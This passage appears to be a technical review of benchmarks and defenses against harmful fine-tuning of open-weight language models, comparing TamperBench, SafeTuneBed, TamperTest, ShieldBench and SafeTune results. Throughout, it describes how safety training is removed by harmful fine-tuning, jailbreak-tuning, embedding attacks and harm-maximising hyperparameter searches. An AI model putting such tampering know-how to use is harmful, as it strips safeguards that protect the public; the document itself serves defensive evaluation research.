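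Starting safety is another possible explanation. Hsu and colleagues used it to explain why Llama-3 needed more corrections than Llama-2. It fits the results of Vishnubhotla and colleagues reasonably well, since the two 8B models began with similar harm scores (5.1% for Llama and 6.8% for Qwen) and responded similarly to SafeLoRA. It would also explain the bad results on Science10k. Plain LoRA had left both 8B models slightly less harmful than they started, so SafeLoRA had no lost safety to restore and could only disturb a safe model. But Qwen-4B, which started at 27.0%, also became safer with plain LoRA on Science10k, and SafeLoRA improved it further. Four models are too few to separate the effect of starting safety from that of size.

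The difference between chat and base weights may also vary between model families, because it includes everything the developer taught the model after pretraining. For Qwen3, that included a lot of mathematical reasoning. Pulling an update towards this difference could restore mathematical skill along with refusals, which would explain why SafeLoRA raised the Qwen models' GSM8K scores. Merely shrinking the update could also raise them if training on GSM8K's short solutions had made a capable model worse.

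Repeating an experiment that Hsu and colleagues ran on Llama-2 would help to decide between these explanations for Qwen. They replaced the base model with a chat model whose safety they had removed by harmful fine-tuning, so that the difference contained mostly safety training. SafeLoRA worked almost equally well. If the same replacement on Qwen kept the reduction in harm but removed the improvement in math, the non-safety content of the original difference would be the likely cause of that improvement. Testing a random matrix of the same size would show how much of the effect is shrinkage alone.

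Chat format is the most speculative explanation. Llama and Qwen models use different markers to separate the user's turn from the model's, and Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before they answer. A model may refuse less reliably when the test format differs from the one in its safety training. Format can change a safety measurement, as it did for TAR's first checkpoint. There is no comparable measurement for SafeLoRA or SaLoRA, but getting one would only require testing the existing checkpoints in two formats.

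## TamperBench: one protocol for many defenses

The groups that tested SafeLoRA and SaLoRA used different training data, judges and learning rates, so their results could differ because of the models or because of any of these choices. Testing every model with the same attacks removes much of this uncertainty. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench* to do this for open-weight models, partly because the papers behind four well-known defenses, including TAR and Vaccine, had no safety test in common. They released the benchmark in February, building on their smaller framework SafeTuneBed, and a revised paper followed at the KDD conference in August.

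### How the benchmark works

The benchmark covers 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with defenses. Each faces nine kinds of tampering:

- two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, one with LoRA and one that trains all the weights
- three kinds of openly harmful fine-tuning, one of them in a language other than English
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful answers paired with a jailbreak prompt
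- one embedding attack, which leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model.

For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, the procedure is:

1. Let a search program choose the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps.
2. Fine-tune the model with those settings.
3. Measure its StrongREJECT score and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions on 14 academic subjects.
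4. Repeat for 40 trials. The program uses the earlier results to look for settings that make the model more harmful.
5. Discard every trial in which MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by more than 10% of its starting value.
6. Report the highest StrongREJECT score among the remaining trials.

With eight kinds of fine-tuning, this comes to 21 × 8 × 40, or 6,720 fine-tuned models. Hossain and colleagues summarize each model's results by its highest score under any attack (the worst case) and its average score over the malicious attacks.

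The search addresses a weakness in the original tests of RepNoise and TAR, two defenses that held under some training settings and failed under others. If 5% of all settings break a defense, 40 random settings have an 87% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.95^40). A search that learns from its earlier trials should do better.

The limit on capability loss excludes models that comply with every request but can no longer do anything useful. In an earlier version of the paper, searching without this limit reduced one defended Llama model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 40% to 0%. The limit is hard to apply precisely, though. For a model that starts at 44%, a 10% loss is 4.4 percentage points. The earlier version measured accuracy on 140 questions, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points, so chance could easily determine whether a trial counted. The current version uses 560 questions,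 which halves the standard error.

Even with 40 trials, the reported maximum may fall short of the worst an attacker could do. The search optimizes only for harm, so it can use up trials on settings that ruin the model's capability and are discarded in step 5. The amount of training data is also fixed. When the researchers gave one LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64, the scores of the strongest trials rose from about 0.63 to 0.70.

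### Results for different model families

For every model, including the five defended ones, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while staying within the capability limit. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack.

Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The effect of this further training was opposite in the two main families. The earlier version gives these scores for the 8B models:

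| Model | Average over malicious attacks | Worst case | Share of harmful requests refused after malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 19% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.88 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.83 | 0.91 | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B (post-trained) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 19% |

Instruction training made Llama models more harmful after tampering, while post-training made Qwen models less harmful. The researchers call some of these differences small and possibly not significant, and the current paper says only that there "may be" an effect. But the average scores show the same pattern at all three Llama sizes and all four Qwen sizes. If the direction were random at each size, the chance of all the Llama results going one way and all the Qwen results going the other would be about 1 in 64.

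Llama's pattern seems to be due to the quality of the answers. The tampered base and instruct models refuse about equally often, but the instruct models give more specific and convincing answers when they comply. Llama base models often continue a prompt instead of answering it. In a small manual check, the untampered 1B base model did this for nine out of ten prompts. The post-trained Qwen models, by contrast, refused more often than their base versions and gave less detailed harmful answers.

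Lower answer quality also makes small models look safer than they are. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.69 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.83. They refused at similar rates (15% and 12%), but the smaller model gave worse answers. Counting only refusals would miss this difference, while using only StrongREJECT scores could make small models seem harder to tamper with.

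TamperBench also includes preliminary attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. It tests defenses only on models with up to 8 billion, so the results don't show whether any defense works better or worse in larger models.

### Five checkpoints released by their inventors

The first test of defenses used weights that the defenses' inventors had published, all based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This avoids the risk of building a defense incorrectly, but it tests only one training run of each. Besides TAR, the defenses were:

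- ReFAT, which simulates the removal of the model's refusal behavior during training
- Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the internal activations behind harmful answers
- LAT, which trains the model while an attack disturbs its activations
- CRL, which extends Circuit Breakers.

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, introduced CRL as a defense against jailbreak prompts and embedding attacks. It starts with a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy on harmless and harmful examples. On harmless examples, the new activations should stay close to the original ones. On harmful examples, they should move away from the original activations and towards their own average, so that different harmful requests all lead to much the same internal state. The harmful part of the loss is:

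loss = max(0, d(new, average) − d(new, original) + m)

Here d is a distance between activations and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero when the new activation is closer to the average than to the original by at least m, so beyond that point it no longer increases the separation. Simko and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and found it less effective on Mistral. They didn't test whether the protection survives further fine-tuning.

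In the earlier version of TamperBench, the CRL checkpoint's average score was 0.25 below the undefended model's, the largest reduction among the defenses, but its worst-case score was only 0.01 lower. CRL therefore made several attacks less effective while leaving the model almost as vulnerable to the strongest one.

Attackers may need more computing time when the average is lower, but they can try several kinds of tampering on the same checkpoint and use published benchmarks to see which is usually strongest.

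TAR reduced both scores but had already damaged the model before any tampering. Its checkpoint scored 16% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 44% for the undefended model and 10% for guessing. 22% of its answers didn't give the letter the question asked for. When a language model graded the full answers instead, accuracy rose only to 24%, so most of the loss was in the defended model's ability to answer the questions.

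The low starting accuracy also makes TAR's harm scores harder to interpret. A 10% relative loss from 16% accuracy is 1.6 points, or about two of the 140 questions in the earlier version. An attack that left the model's knowledge intact could easily fail this test by chance, and the benchmark would then discard the trial no matter how harmful the model had become. This could make TAR look more resistant than it is.

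### Seven defenses trained from scratch

For the second test, Hossain and colleagues built seven alignment-stage defenses themselves and applied them to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They included CRL and TAR again, so each method was trained a second time by people other than those who produced the first checkpoint, although Samuel Simko and Zhijing Jin worked on both CRL and TamperBench.

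Booster, which earlier comparisons used as a baseline, tries to make harmful training less effective. According to *Booster* (2024), each training step measures the model's loss on harmful answers, simulates one small step of harmful fine-tuning, and measures the loss again. A large fall means that the model learns harmful behavior quickly, so the training objective penalizes the fall:

objective = f(w) + λ × [h(w) − h(w − α × g)]

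In this formula, w stands for the weights, f for the loss on safe answers and h for the loss on harmful ones. The vector g is the direction in which h changes fastest, scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the simulated step. How strongly the penalty counts relative to ordinary safety training depends on λ.

The other four methods work in different ways:

- CTRL relies on curated safe training text.
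- RSN-Tune looks for neurons that are consistently active on harmful requests, leaves out those that ordinary tasks need, and trains the rest on refusals.
- SDD trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests. Later harmful fine-tuning is then supposed to damage the model's general ability as well.
- T-Vaccine applies safety training to the layers that matter most for safety while disturbing their activations.

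None of the seven defenses gave reliable protection against the full search. Scores for Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD were within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the three models. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. TAR, CTRL and T-Vaccine also reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy, which is a serious drawback for a safeguard that an attacker can remove.

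The choice of prompts could account for differences this small. A score between 0 and 1 with an average of p has a standard deviation of at most √(p(1 − p)). If each of TAR's two scores comes from one model answering StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, the 95% margin on the difference is at most:

1.96 × √((0.85 × 0.15 + 0.79 × 0.21) / 313) = 0.06

TAR's gain of 0.06 is at this limit, before accounting for variation between training runs. Using the same prompts for both models would narrow the margin, but the paper doesn't report the paired results needed to calculate the narrower margin. The test does rule out gains of the size that many defense papers report, since a true gain of 0.3 or more would very probably have been visible.

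SDD's result is particularly discouraging because the benchmark's capability limit should favor it. SDD is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model, and the benchmark discards trials with that damage, so attacks that succeed only by ruining the model don't count against SDD. The search still found settings that raised harm to about the undefended level without much loss of capability.

### Whether the re-implementations were correct

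A defense can fail a re-test because of a faulty reimplementation, as may have happened with SaLoRA. Hossain and colleagues describe how they checked their implementations, and the results of those checks differ by method.

TamperBench's implementation of T-Vaccine has the strongest support. TamperBench copied most of the code from the original and repeated an experiment in which 10% of Llama-2-7B's fine-tuning data was harmful. The defended model gave harmful answers 7% of the time, compared with 15% in the original results, and its task accuracy was almost the same. T-Vaccine's failure on newer models is therefore unlikely to come from a coding error.

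TamperBench also copied TAR's code. Against five attacks from the TAR paper, its defended model averaged 0.717 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.760 for the undefended model. This small improvement fits the modest benefit that the TAR paper reported for its refusal version.

For SDD, the published learning rate had little effect, so the researchers used one 40 times higher. Their results then broadly matched the original ones: the defense held against fine-tuning on 10 examples, and fine-tuning on 50 or 100 examples reduced general ability. SDD failed the main test with this altered recipe, but the published recipe would probably have done no better.

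The researchers could not get RSN-Tune to work even against harmless fine-tuning, and the original code also showed no benefit when they ran it. This suggests a problem with the method, or instructions missing from its description, more than a mistake in the new code. RSN-Tune's failure is also more basic than Booster's, because they found no setting where RSN-Tune helped, whereas Booster worked well in a milder test.

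### Tuned defenses against a weaker attack

The main test may be unfair to defenses that need different settings for each model. The attacker gets 40 trials to find good settings, while a defense with default settings gets one. The RepNoise paper searched for new settings for every model, and Booster is also sensitive to its settings. On Llama-2-7B, the Booster paper reports a harm score of 5.2% with λ at 20, 23.4% at 50 and 77.2% at 100, compared with 33.7% for no defense.

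Hossain and colleagues examined this objection by weakening the attack and tuning the defenses. Tuned Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. That drop is far too large to be sampling error from the 313 prompts, and it shows that Booster can work on a model released well after the method. On Llama-3-8B, however, tuned Booster still left a score of 0.41.

The original experiments give a similar, if weaker, hint that Booster suits Qwen. In *Booster*, the researchers fine-tuned three models on movie reviews mixed with 10% harmful data:

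| Model | Harm score, undefended | With Booster | Share of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33.7% | 8.3% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.3% | 11.2% | 83% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 25.5% | 1.6% | 94% |

Booster did best on Qwen in both studies, but the Qwen and Llama models differ in many ways besides family. For example, Llama-3-8B is a base model, so Booster had to teach it to refuse as well as make the refusals last, while Qwen3-8B had already learned to refuse. Testing tuned Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct would help separate the effect of earlier safety training from that of model family.

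The score of 0.07 may also be slightly too good, because the toolkit tunes a defense by choosing the settings with the lowest StrongREJECT score after an attack, and the researchers may have reported the score from that same attack.

A developer can improve a defense by searching for better settings before releasing the model. But settings that work against a weak attack may not hold against a strong one, and the developer can't know how hard an attacker will try.

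### Two evaluators for the same score

TamperBench can calculate the StrongREJECT score in two ways. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini applies a rubric: it decides whether the model refused and rates the answer's specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. The score for one answer is then:

score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

The other evaluator is a small Gemma model trained to predict the rubric's overall score directly. It is cheaper and runs locally, but it doesn't give separate ratings. The earlier version reports these averages over the malicious attacks:

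| Model | Rubric with GPT-4o-mini | Trained Gemma model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| The same with CRL | 0.62 at most | 0.52 |
| The same with TAR | 0.68 at most | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The two upper limits follow from the refusal rates. Under the rubric, the CRL model refused 38% of requests after malicious attacks and the TAR model refused 32%, compared with 15% for the undefended model. Every refusal scores 0, so the average can't exceed 0.62 for CRL or 0.68 for TAR. If their other answers were as detailed as the undefended model's, the scores would be about 0.56 for CRL and 0.61 for TAR. The gains would then be 0.21 for CRL and 0.16 for TAR, compared with 0.25 and 0.21 under the Gemma evaluator. The defenses helped on average under both evaluators, but the size of the gain may differ between them.

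Their results seem to differ more on TAR's worst case. The earlier paper reports that TAR lowers the worst-case score by 0.21 from the undefended model's 0.88, which would leave 0.67. It also reports that every model with more than 1 billion parameters exceeded 0.77, and TAR's model has 8 billion. The two statements probably rely on different evaluators. If so, TAR lowers the worst-case score by 0.21 under one evaluator and by less than 0.11 under the other.

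The choice of evaluator matters even more for comparisons between families. Undefended Qwen3-8B scores 0.03 below Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the rubric and 0.20 below it with the Gemma model. By the Gemma scores, it is about as resistant to tampering as the Llama model with TAR. A researcher with only those scores might conclude that choosing Qwen protects as well as adding TAR to Llama, but the rubric scores give little support for this.

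Simko and colleagues had found a bigger disagreement in their own tests of CRL. After embedding attacks on Llama-3-8B, HarmBench's classifier rated 65.9% of the attacks as successful, while a StrongREJECT evaluator rated 12.2% as successful. For a variant of CRL with extra adversarial training, the figures were 75.6% and 4.9%, so the two evaluators ranked the variants in opposite orders. Simko and colleagues say the HarmBench classifier often relies on the first words of an answer. CRL is designed to make a model produce nonsense when it starts to answer a harmful request, so the evaluators can disagree about an answer that starts by complying and then becomes nonsense.

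StrongREJECT is better suited to such a defense because its score reflects whether the answer would be useful. Still, TamperBench's scores depend on one harm measure. Across tampered models, increases in StrongREJECT scores correlate at 0.71 with increases on JailbreakBench, but only at 0.54 with increases on Policy-Eval, another test of harmful compliance. These correlations are strong enough to confirm that tampering does harm in general, but too weak to rank defenses with similar scores.

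### From leading defense to little protection

Readers of different accounts of TamperBench could reach opposite conclusions about CRL. In February 2026, FAR.AI, a research organization that helped build the benchmark, listed it on the profile page *Saad Hossain* with the finding that "Triplet is the strongest alignment-stage defense". The abstract on FAR.AI's *TamperBench* page called Triplet "a leading alignment-stage defense", and the abstract on the ICLR website describes Triplet as often the most robust. The KDD paper's abstract doesn't mention Triplet and states that current alignment-stage defenses "largely fail to withstand attack sweeps".

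Triplet and CRL are the same defense. Simko and colleagues call it "Triplet" in all their results, after the triplet loss, which compares each activation with two others. TamperBench's current main text calls it CRL, though an appendix still uses "Triplet".

Several parts of the benchmark changed between the two versions:

| | Earlier version | KDD version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of the data in jailbreak-tuning | 2% | 100% |
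| MMLU-Pro questions | 140 | 560 |
| Defended models | Five released checkpoints | The same five, plus seven defenses built from scratch |
| Lowest worst-case score among the 21 models | Above 0.68 | Above 0.74 |

The first change made the attacks harder to resist. The earlier version hid a few harmful examples among harmless ones, as a customer might to get past the filters of a company's fine-tuning service. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no filter to avoid and can train on harmful data alone. The new setting fits the benchmark's purpose better, but it means the two versions' scores aren't directly comparable.

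The conclusions conflict less than their wording suggests. In the earlier results, CRL had the lowest average score and almost no benefit in the worst case, so one could already call it both the strongest defense tested and a failure against a determined attacker. The early abstracts used the more favorable description. The newer abstract, which two of CRL's inventors co-wrote, is closer to the benchmark's stated aim of measuring the greatest damage an attacker can do.

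Readers who rely on summaries may miss this revision, since the February finding can still appear in search results and later papers. Anyone who cites TamperBench in support of CRL should give the version and say whether the claim is about the average or the worst case.

### Which users the results describe

Several of these defenses were designed for an easier problem than TamperBench's. CRL's inventors wanted to stop jailbreaks and never claimed that it would resist fine-tuning attacks, and the benchmark shows that its protection doesn't extend to them. Booster and T-Vaccine are for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) mixes some harmful examples into ordinary tasks and trains at a learning rate of 0.00001, as Booster's experiments do. TamperBench's search allows rates up to 100 times higher, and its malicious attacks can use entirely harmful data.

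A company that controls the learning rate and screens the data doesn't need a defense that survives those conditions. Booster may therefore still help such a company despite failing in the full search, and its success on Qwen3-8B against the weaker attack is some evidence that it can. But even in its original tests, Booster weakened at dataset sizes an ordinary customer could use. With 10% harmful data, the harm score rose from 3.8% after fine-tuning on 500 examples to 50.9% after 2,500.

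The harsh test is the right one for publishers of open weights, because an attacker can easily get around a defense that works only at a low learning rate.

The results for harmless fine-tuning are harder to apply to ordinary users. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.34 after it, while the Llama-3-8B models averaged between 0.41 and 0.62. These are the most harmful outcomes among 40 trials, and the search included up to 19 passes through the data. The median trial would be a better, though still imperfect, forecast for someone who isn't trying to weaken the model's refusals. A search for the best task performance, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend, would be better still.

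TamperBench also leaves out most defenses that act during or after fine-tuning, such as SafeLoRA, SaLoRA, AsFT and GuardSpace. That makes sense for a benchmark of open-weight models, but its poor results for alignment-stage defenses don't apply to methods a company uses on its own fine-tuned models.

### Forty trials without repeated seeds

Hossain and colleagues report no repeated seeds and no spread for any score. The sample attack in CriticalML's official *TamperBench* repository sets a single seed of 42. If the published trials followed this example, the search varied the training settings but kept the seed fixed. The search could then miss that a defense like RepNoise breaks under some data orders and holds under others, although changing the batch size or the number of steps would also change what the model learns and when.

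The maximum over 40 noisy trials is biased upward. Much of this bias should cancel when researchers subtract a defended model's score from an undefended one's, because both scores are maxima over the same number of trials. It won't always cancel, though. If a defense holds in most trials and collapses in one, its reported score depends entirely on that run. An undefended model may have 20 trials with almost equally high scores, so losing any one of them would hardly change its result. The defended model's score is then much less certain, and the benchmark doesn't report this difference.

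Repeating the most harmful trial for each model and attack with new seeds would solve both problems. Five seeds for each of the 168 combinations of model and fine-tuning attack would take 840 more runs, or an eighth of the computing already spent on fine-tuning. The average of the new runs would not be biased by the selection of the most harmful trial, and their range would show whether a gain such as TAR's 0.06 was larger than the variation between seeds.

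## SafeTuneBed, TamperTest and ShieldBench

Three smaller suites add to what TamperBench measures. SafeTuneBed compares defenses on training data with different amounts of harmful content, TamperTest measures safety repeatedly during fine-tuning, and ShieldBench tests whether direct edits to a model's weights last.

### Clean and poisoned data in SafeTuneBed

SafeTuneBed appeared at a workshop in 2025. Hossain and colleagues describe it as an earlier version of TamperBench, so the two suites aren't independent. It can run defenses from all three stages, but its published comparison covers only Vaccine, an alignment-stage defense, and Lisa, a fine-tuning-stage defense. Vaccine disturbs the model's activations during safety training to make its refusals less sensitive to later changes. SafeTuneBed's developers trained both defenses themselves instead of using released checkpoints.

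Every run starts from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The seven training datasets are movie reviews, AGNEWS, GSM8K, dialogue summaries, database queries, Alpaca and Dolly. Each comes in a clean version and in versions where 5% or 30% of the examples are harmful ones from BeaverTails. After training on Alpaca with 30% harmful data, the models had these scores, apparently on AdvBench:

| | Attack success | Average harm rating (1 to 5) |
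|---|---|---|
| Undefended LoRA | 38.5% | 3.53 |
| Vaccine | 38.5% | 3.28 |
| Lisa | 18.6% | 2.01 |

Lisa gained 19.9 points. If the test used all 520 AdvBench prompts, the 95% margin of error from the choice of prompts is 5.4 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be sampling error. Vaccine gained nothing on one measure and 0.25 on the other.

The result reverses on clean data, where Lisa's attack success rate reached 39%, while the rates for undefended LoRA and Vaccine were between 12% and 25%, depending on the dataset. A company whose customers rarely upload harmful data could therefore make its models less safe by adopting Lisa, although Lisa would better protect them against the few customers who do.

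The Lisa results on Alpaca also depend on an unusual schedule. Each cycle had 675 steps on the user's data and 75 on safety data, but the run had only 783 steps, from about 50,000 examples in batches of 64. It completed little more than one cycle, compared with about ten for the dialogue summaries. Stopping the Alpaca run a few hundred steps earlier or later might have changed its harm score substantially.

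The attack success rate comes from a search for refusal phrases. These include "illegal" and "unethical", so a harmful answer containing either word counts as a refusal. A model trained on movie reviews may also give one-word answers, as the BoolQ models did, and the search would count these as successful attacks. GPT-4o-mini's harm ratings don't have this weakness, and they were also higher for Lisa on clean data (up to 3.04, against 2.64 for the other two).

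The second test set has about 137 prompts. The developers took the 330 prompts of Qi, Zeng and colleagues, reserved 55 for building defenses, and tested on half of the rest. They averaged results over three seeds but mention this only when describing the tests, so they may have repeated the testing without retraining the models.

### Safety during fine-tuning in TamperTest

Most researchers measure safety once before fine-tuning and once after. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) points out that this treats a model that fails at step 50 the same as one that stays safe for 400 steps, if both end in the same state. It instead tests each model at the start of a 500-step attack and after every 100 steps.

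Like the re-test of TAR, TamperTest measures hazardous knowledge and not refusal. Safety is 1 minus the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions of WMDP. Capability is its average accuracy on three general tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) adds up their product over an attack of T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

All the published values are below 1, so Dahlgren and Muhamed evidently divided the integral by the number of steps, which makes the result an average.

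Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout the attack, and their safety changes as follows:

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both start with a product of 0.42 and end with 0.18. Joining the measurements with straight lines gives an average of 0.30 for the interval in which each model fails, so the integrals are:

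Model A: (4 × 0.42 + 0.30) / 5 = 0.396

Model B: (0.30 + 4 × 0.18) / 5 = 0.204

Model A's integral is nearly twice as large. But a model that failed at step 10 would get the same result as one that failed at step 90, because no test falls between steps 0 and 100.

Multiplying safety and capability at each step prevents a model from scoring well for having them at different times. For example, a model could have safety of 0.9 and capability of 0.2 in the first half of an attack, then safety of 0.3 and capability of 0.6 in the second. Its TRI would be 0.18, while multiplying its average safety by its average capability would give 0.24.

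The integral is a reasonable measure of how long a defense delays an attacker, but not of how harmful a checkpoint the attacker can get.

### TamperTest's results

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models from four families. Three are released checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with LAT, TAR and Representation Rerouting (RR, also called Circuit Breakers), respectively. They attacked each model by training all its weights on four sequences of biology data at a single learning rate. Each benchmark had 100 fixed questions, and the paper doesn't state the number of seeds.

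| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.358 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama-3-8B with LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.316 |
| Llama-3-8B with RR | 0.297 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.212 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.194 |
| Llama-3-8B with TAR | 0.145 |

The paper concludes that LAT outperforms the undefended baseline, but the lead is only 0.005. Changing the batch size from 8 to 4 lowered the baseline's TRI by 0.022, more than the gap between the baseline and either LAT or RR. The baseline is also Llama-3.1-8B, while the defenses started from Llama-3-8B, so even a large difference could have come from Meta's newer training.

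The small number of questions adds more uncertainty. A safety of 0.5 and a capability of 0.63 would multiply to about the baseline's score, and with 100 safety questions and 300 capability questions, the standard error of that product is about 0.03. Repeating the test at six points in each attack hardly reduces this error, because the questions are always the same. Using the same questions for every model makes comparisons more precise than this figure suggests, but hardly precise enough to establish a lead of 0.005.

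TAR's low score is a much clearer result. The paper's table lists it as 0.145 and the text as 0.161, but TAR is last either way. Its safety averaged 0.917 over the attacks, and its capability averaged 0.144. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that TAR achieves safety by giving up the model's usefulness.

The safety figure probably overstates how much knowledge TAR removed. A safety of 0.917 means an accuracy of 8.3%, while guessing would give an accuracy of about 25% (a safety of 0.75). This suggests that the model often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read, which fits the missing answer letters that Hossain and colleagues found in TAR's output. If the model still has the knowledge, an attacker might recover it by fixing the answer format.

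Comparisons between undefended models are harder to interpret, because their developers did not use any of these methods to remove hazardous knowledge. If a model has the same accuracy a on the hazardous questions and the general ones, its TRI is a(1 − a). This peaks at 0.25 when a is 50% and falls to 0.16 when a is 80%. A more knowledgeable model can therefore have a lower TRI without being easier to tamper with, which may be why Qwen3-4B scored below Qwen3-1.7B.

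### Weight edits in ShieldBench

*ShieldBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether safety interventions persist after they are edited into a model's weights. It includes six methods: Task-Vector Negation, Diverse Inversion, Guided Distortion, AlphaEdit, SafetyLora and TaLoS Sparsity. Task-Vector Negation measures how training on an unwanted behavior changes the weights, then subtracts that change. AlphaEdit limits an edit to directions that should leave the model's other knowledge unchanged.

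ShieldBench applied these methods to several open models and tested the resulting models on safety datasets including HarmBench. It used both greedy decoding and sampling, because an edit that makes refusal only slightly more likely than compliance could look perfect under greedy decoding but fail regularly when a chat service samples its answers.

Their main finding is that persistence "depends critically on weight-space geometry", roughly the directions in which an edit moves the weights and how those directions relate to the rest of the model. This is plausible, since Yang and colleagues also found that models tolerate far more movement in some directions than in others. But the abstract gives no scores for the strength of this dependence and no counts of models, families, prompts or seeds. It mentions "realistic usage conditions" but not further fine-tuning, so the finding may not apply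 to safety erosion at all.

### Defenses that appear in more than one suite

These suites share few defenses, but a newer library, *SafeTune* (not to be confused with SafeTuneBed), adds some overlap. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) re-implemented dozens of methods in it, including Lisa, Vaccine, TAR, AsFT and SafeLoRA. They fine-tuned four models on harmless data from up to five subjects, for 16 combinations of model and subject, and measured how often each model refused prompts from seven benchmarks.

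| Suite | Models | Families | Safety test items | Seeds | Source of the defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTuneBed | 1 | 1 | About 137, plus AdvBench | 3 | Re-implemented |
| TamperTest | 11 | 4 | 100 | Not stated | Released checkpoints |
| ShieldBench | Several | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Edits applied by its developers |
| SafeTune | 4 | 3 | 4,015 | 1 | Re-implemented |

The two suites broadly agree on **Lisa** when the threat is the same, although one used Llama-2 and the other used newer models. Seth and colleagues, who used only harmless data, list it among the methods that barely improve on undefended fine-tuning, and it didn't help on harmless data in SafeTuneBed either. Lisa led the SafeTuneBed comparison at 30% harmful data, which Seth and colleagues didn't test.

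The SafeTune result is hard to check. Seth and colleagues report that Lisa, TAR, AsFT and several other methods had refusal rates of at most 22%, barely above undefended fine-tuning. But in their main results, only one of the 16 undefended models, Llama-3.2-3B trained on code, had a refusal rate below 22% (13.6%). The other 15 refused at least 33% of the time, so a defended model at 22% would have refused less often than any of them. The claim may be based on the Llama-3.2-3B code model alone or on a separate baseline.

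Results for **Vaccine** conflict. It was close to undefended LoRA in SafeTuneBed, but in SafeTune an entry labeled "SafeGrad/Vaccine" raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate after legal training from 51.9% to 93.6%. The rate was 80.3% before fine-tuning, so part of the gain is extra caution rather than preserved safety. SafeGrad and Vaccine are different methods, and the label doesn't show which one produced the score.

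If the defense was Vaccine, the two suites tested different versions of it. SafeTuneBed applied Vaccine during safety training, as the method's inventors intended, with a perturbation of size 0.1. The SafeTune example code applies it during the user's fine-tuning, with a perturbation of size 2.0.

**LAT, RR and TAR** provide the closest comparison, since TamperTest and TamperBench both used released checkpoints:

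| Defense | TRI in TamperTest | Harmful requests refused after malicious attacks in TamperBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 10% |
| LAT | 0.321 | About 9% to 13% |
| RR | 0.297 | About 9% to 13% |
| TAR | 0.145 | 38% |

TAR comes last in one column and first in the other, mostly because the suites use different metrics. In both, TAR made the model safer by the suite's own measure but much less capable. Hossain and colleagues report capability separately, while Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability to get a single score. They also allow a weighted version, safety^p × capability^q. If the undefended Llama averaged 0.5 for safety and 0.63 for capability, TAR would overtake it once p was about two and a half times q. The right weighting depends on whether the developer could accept such a large loss of general ability, which few could.

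The threats differ too, since one suite tests biology knowledge and the other tests refusal. The checkpoints may also differ, because TAR has more than one released checkpoint.

LAT and RR made little difference in either suite. This is the closest match between the two suites' results, but it covers only two defenses on one base model.

TamperTest and TamperBench also share five undefended models: Qwen3 at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2 at 1 and 3 billion. The rank correlation between the models' TRI and their average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks (using the trained Gemma evaluator) is −0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With five models, chance could easily produce anything from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

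The suites overlap too little to establish whether they rank defenses consistently. Much of the missing evidence would be easy to produce. Running StrongREJECT's 313 prompts on the TamperTest models at each of the six steps would show whether refusal and hazardous knowledge respond differently to the same attack. Adding Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a defense would provide the missing baseline for LAT, RR and TAR.
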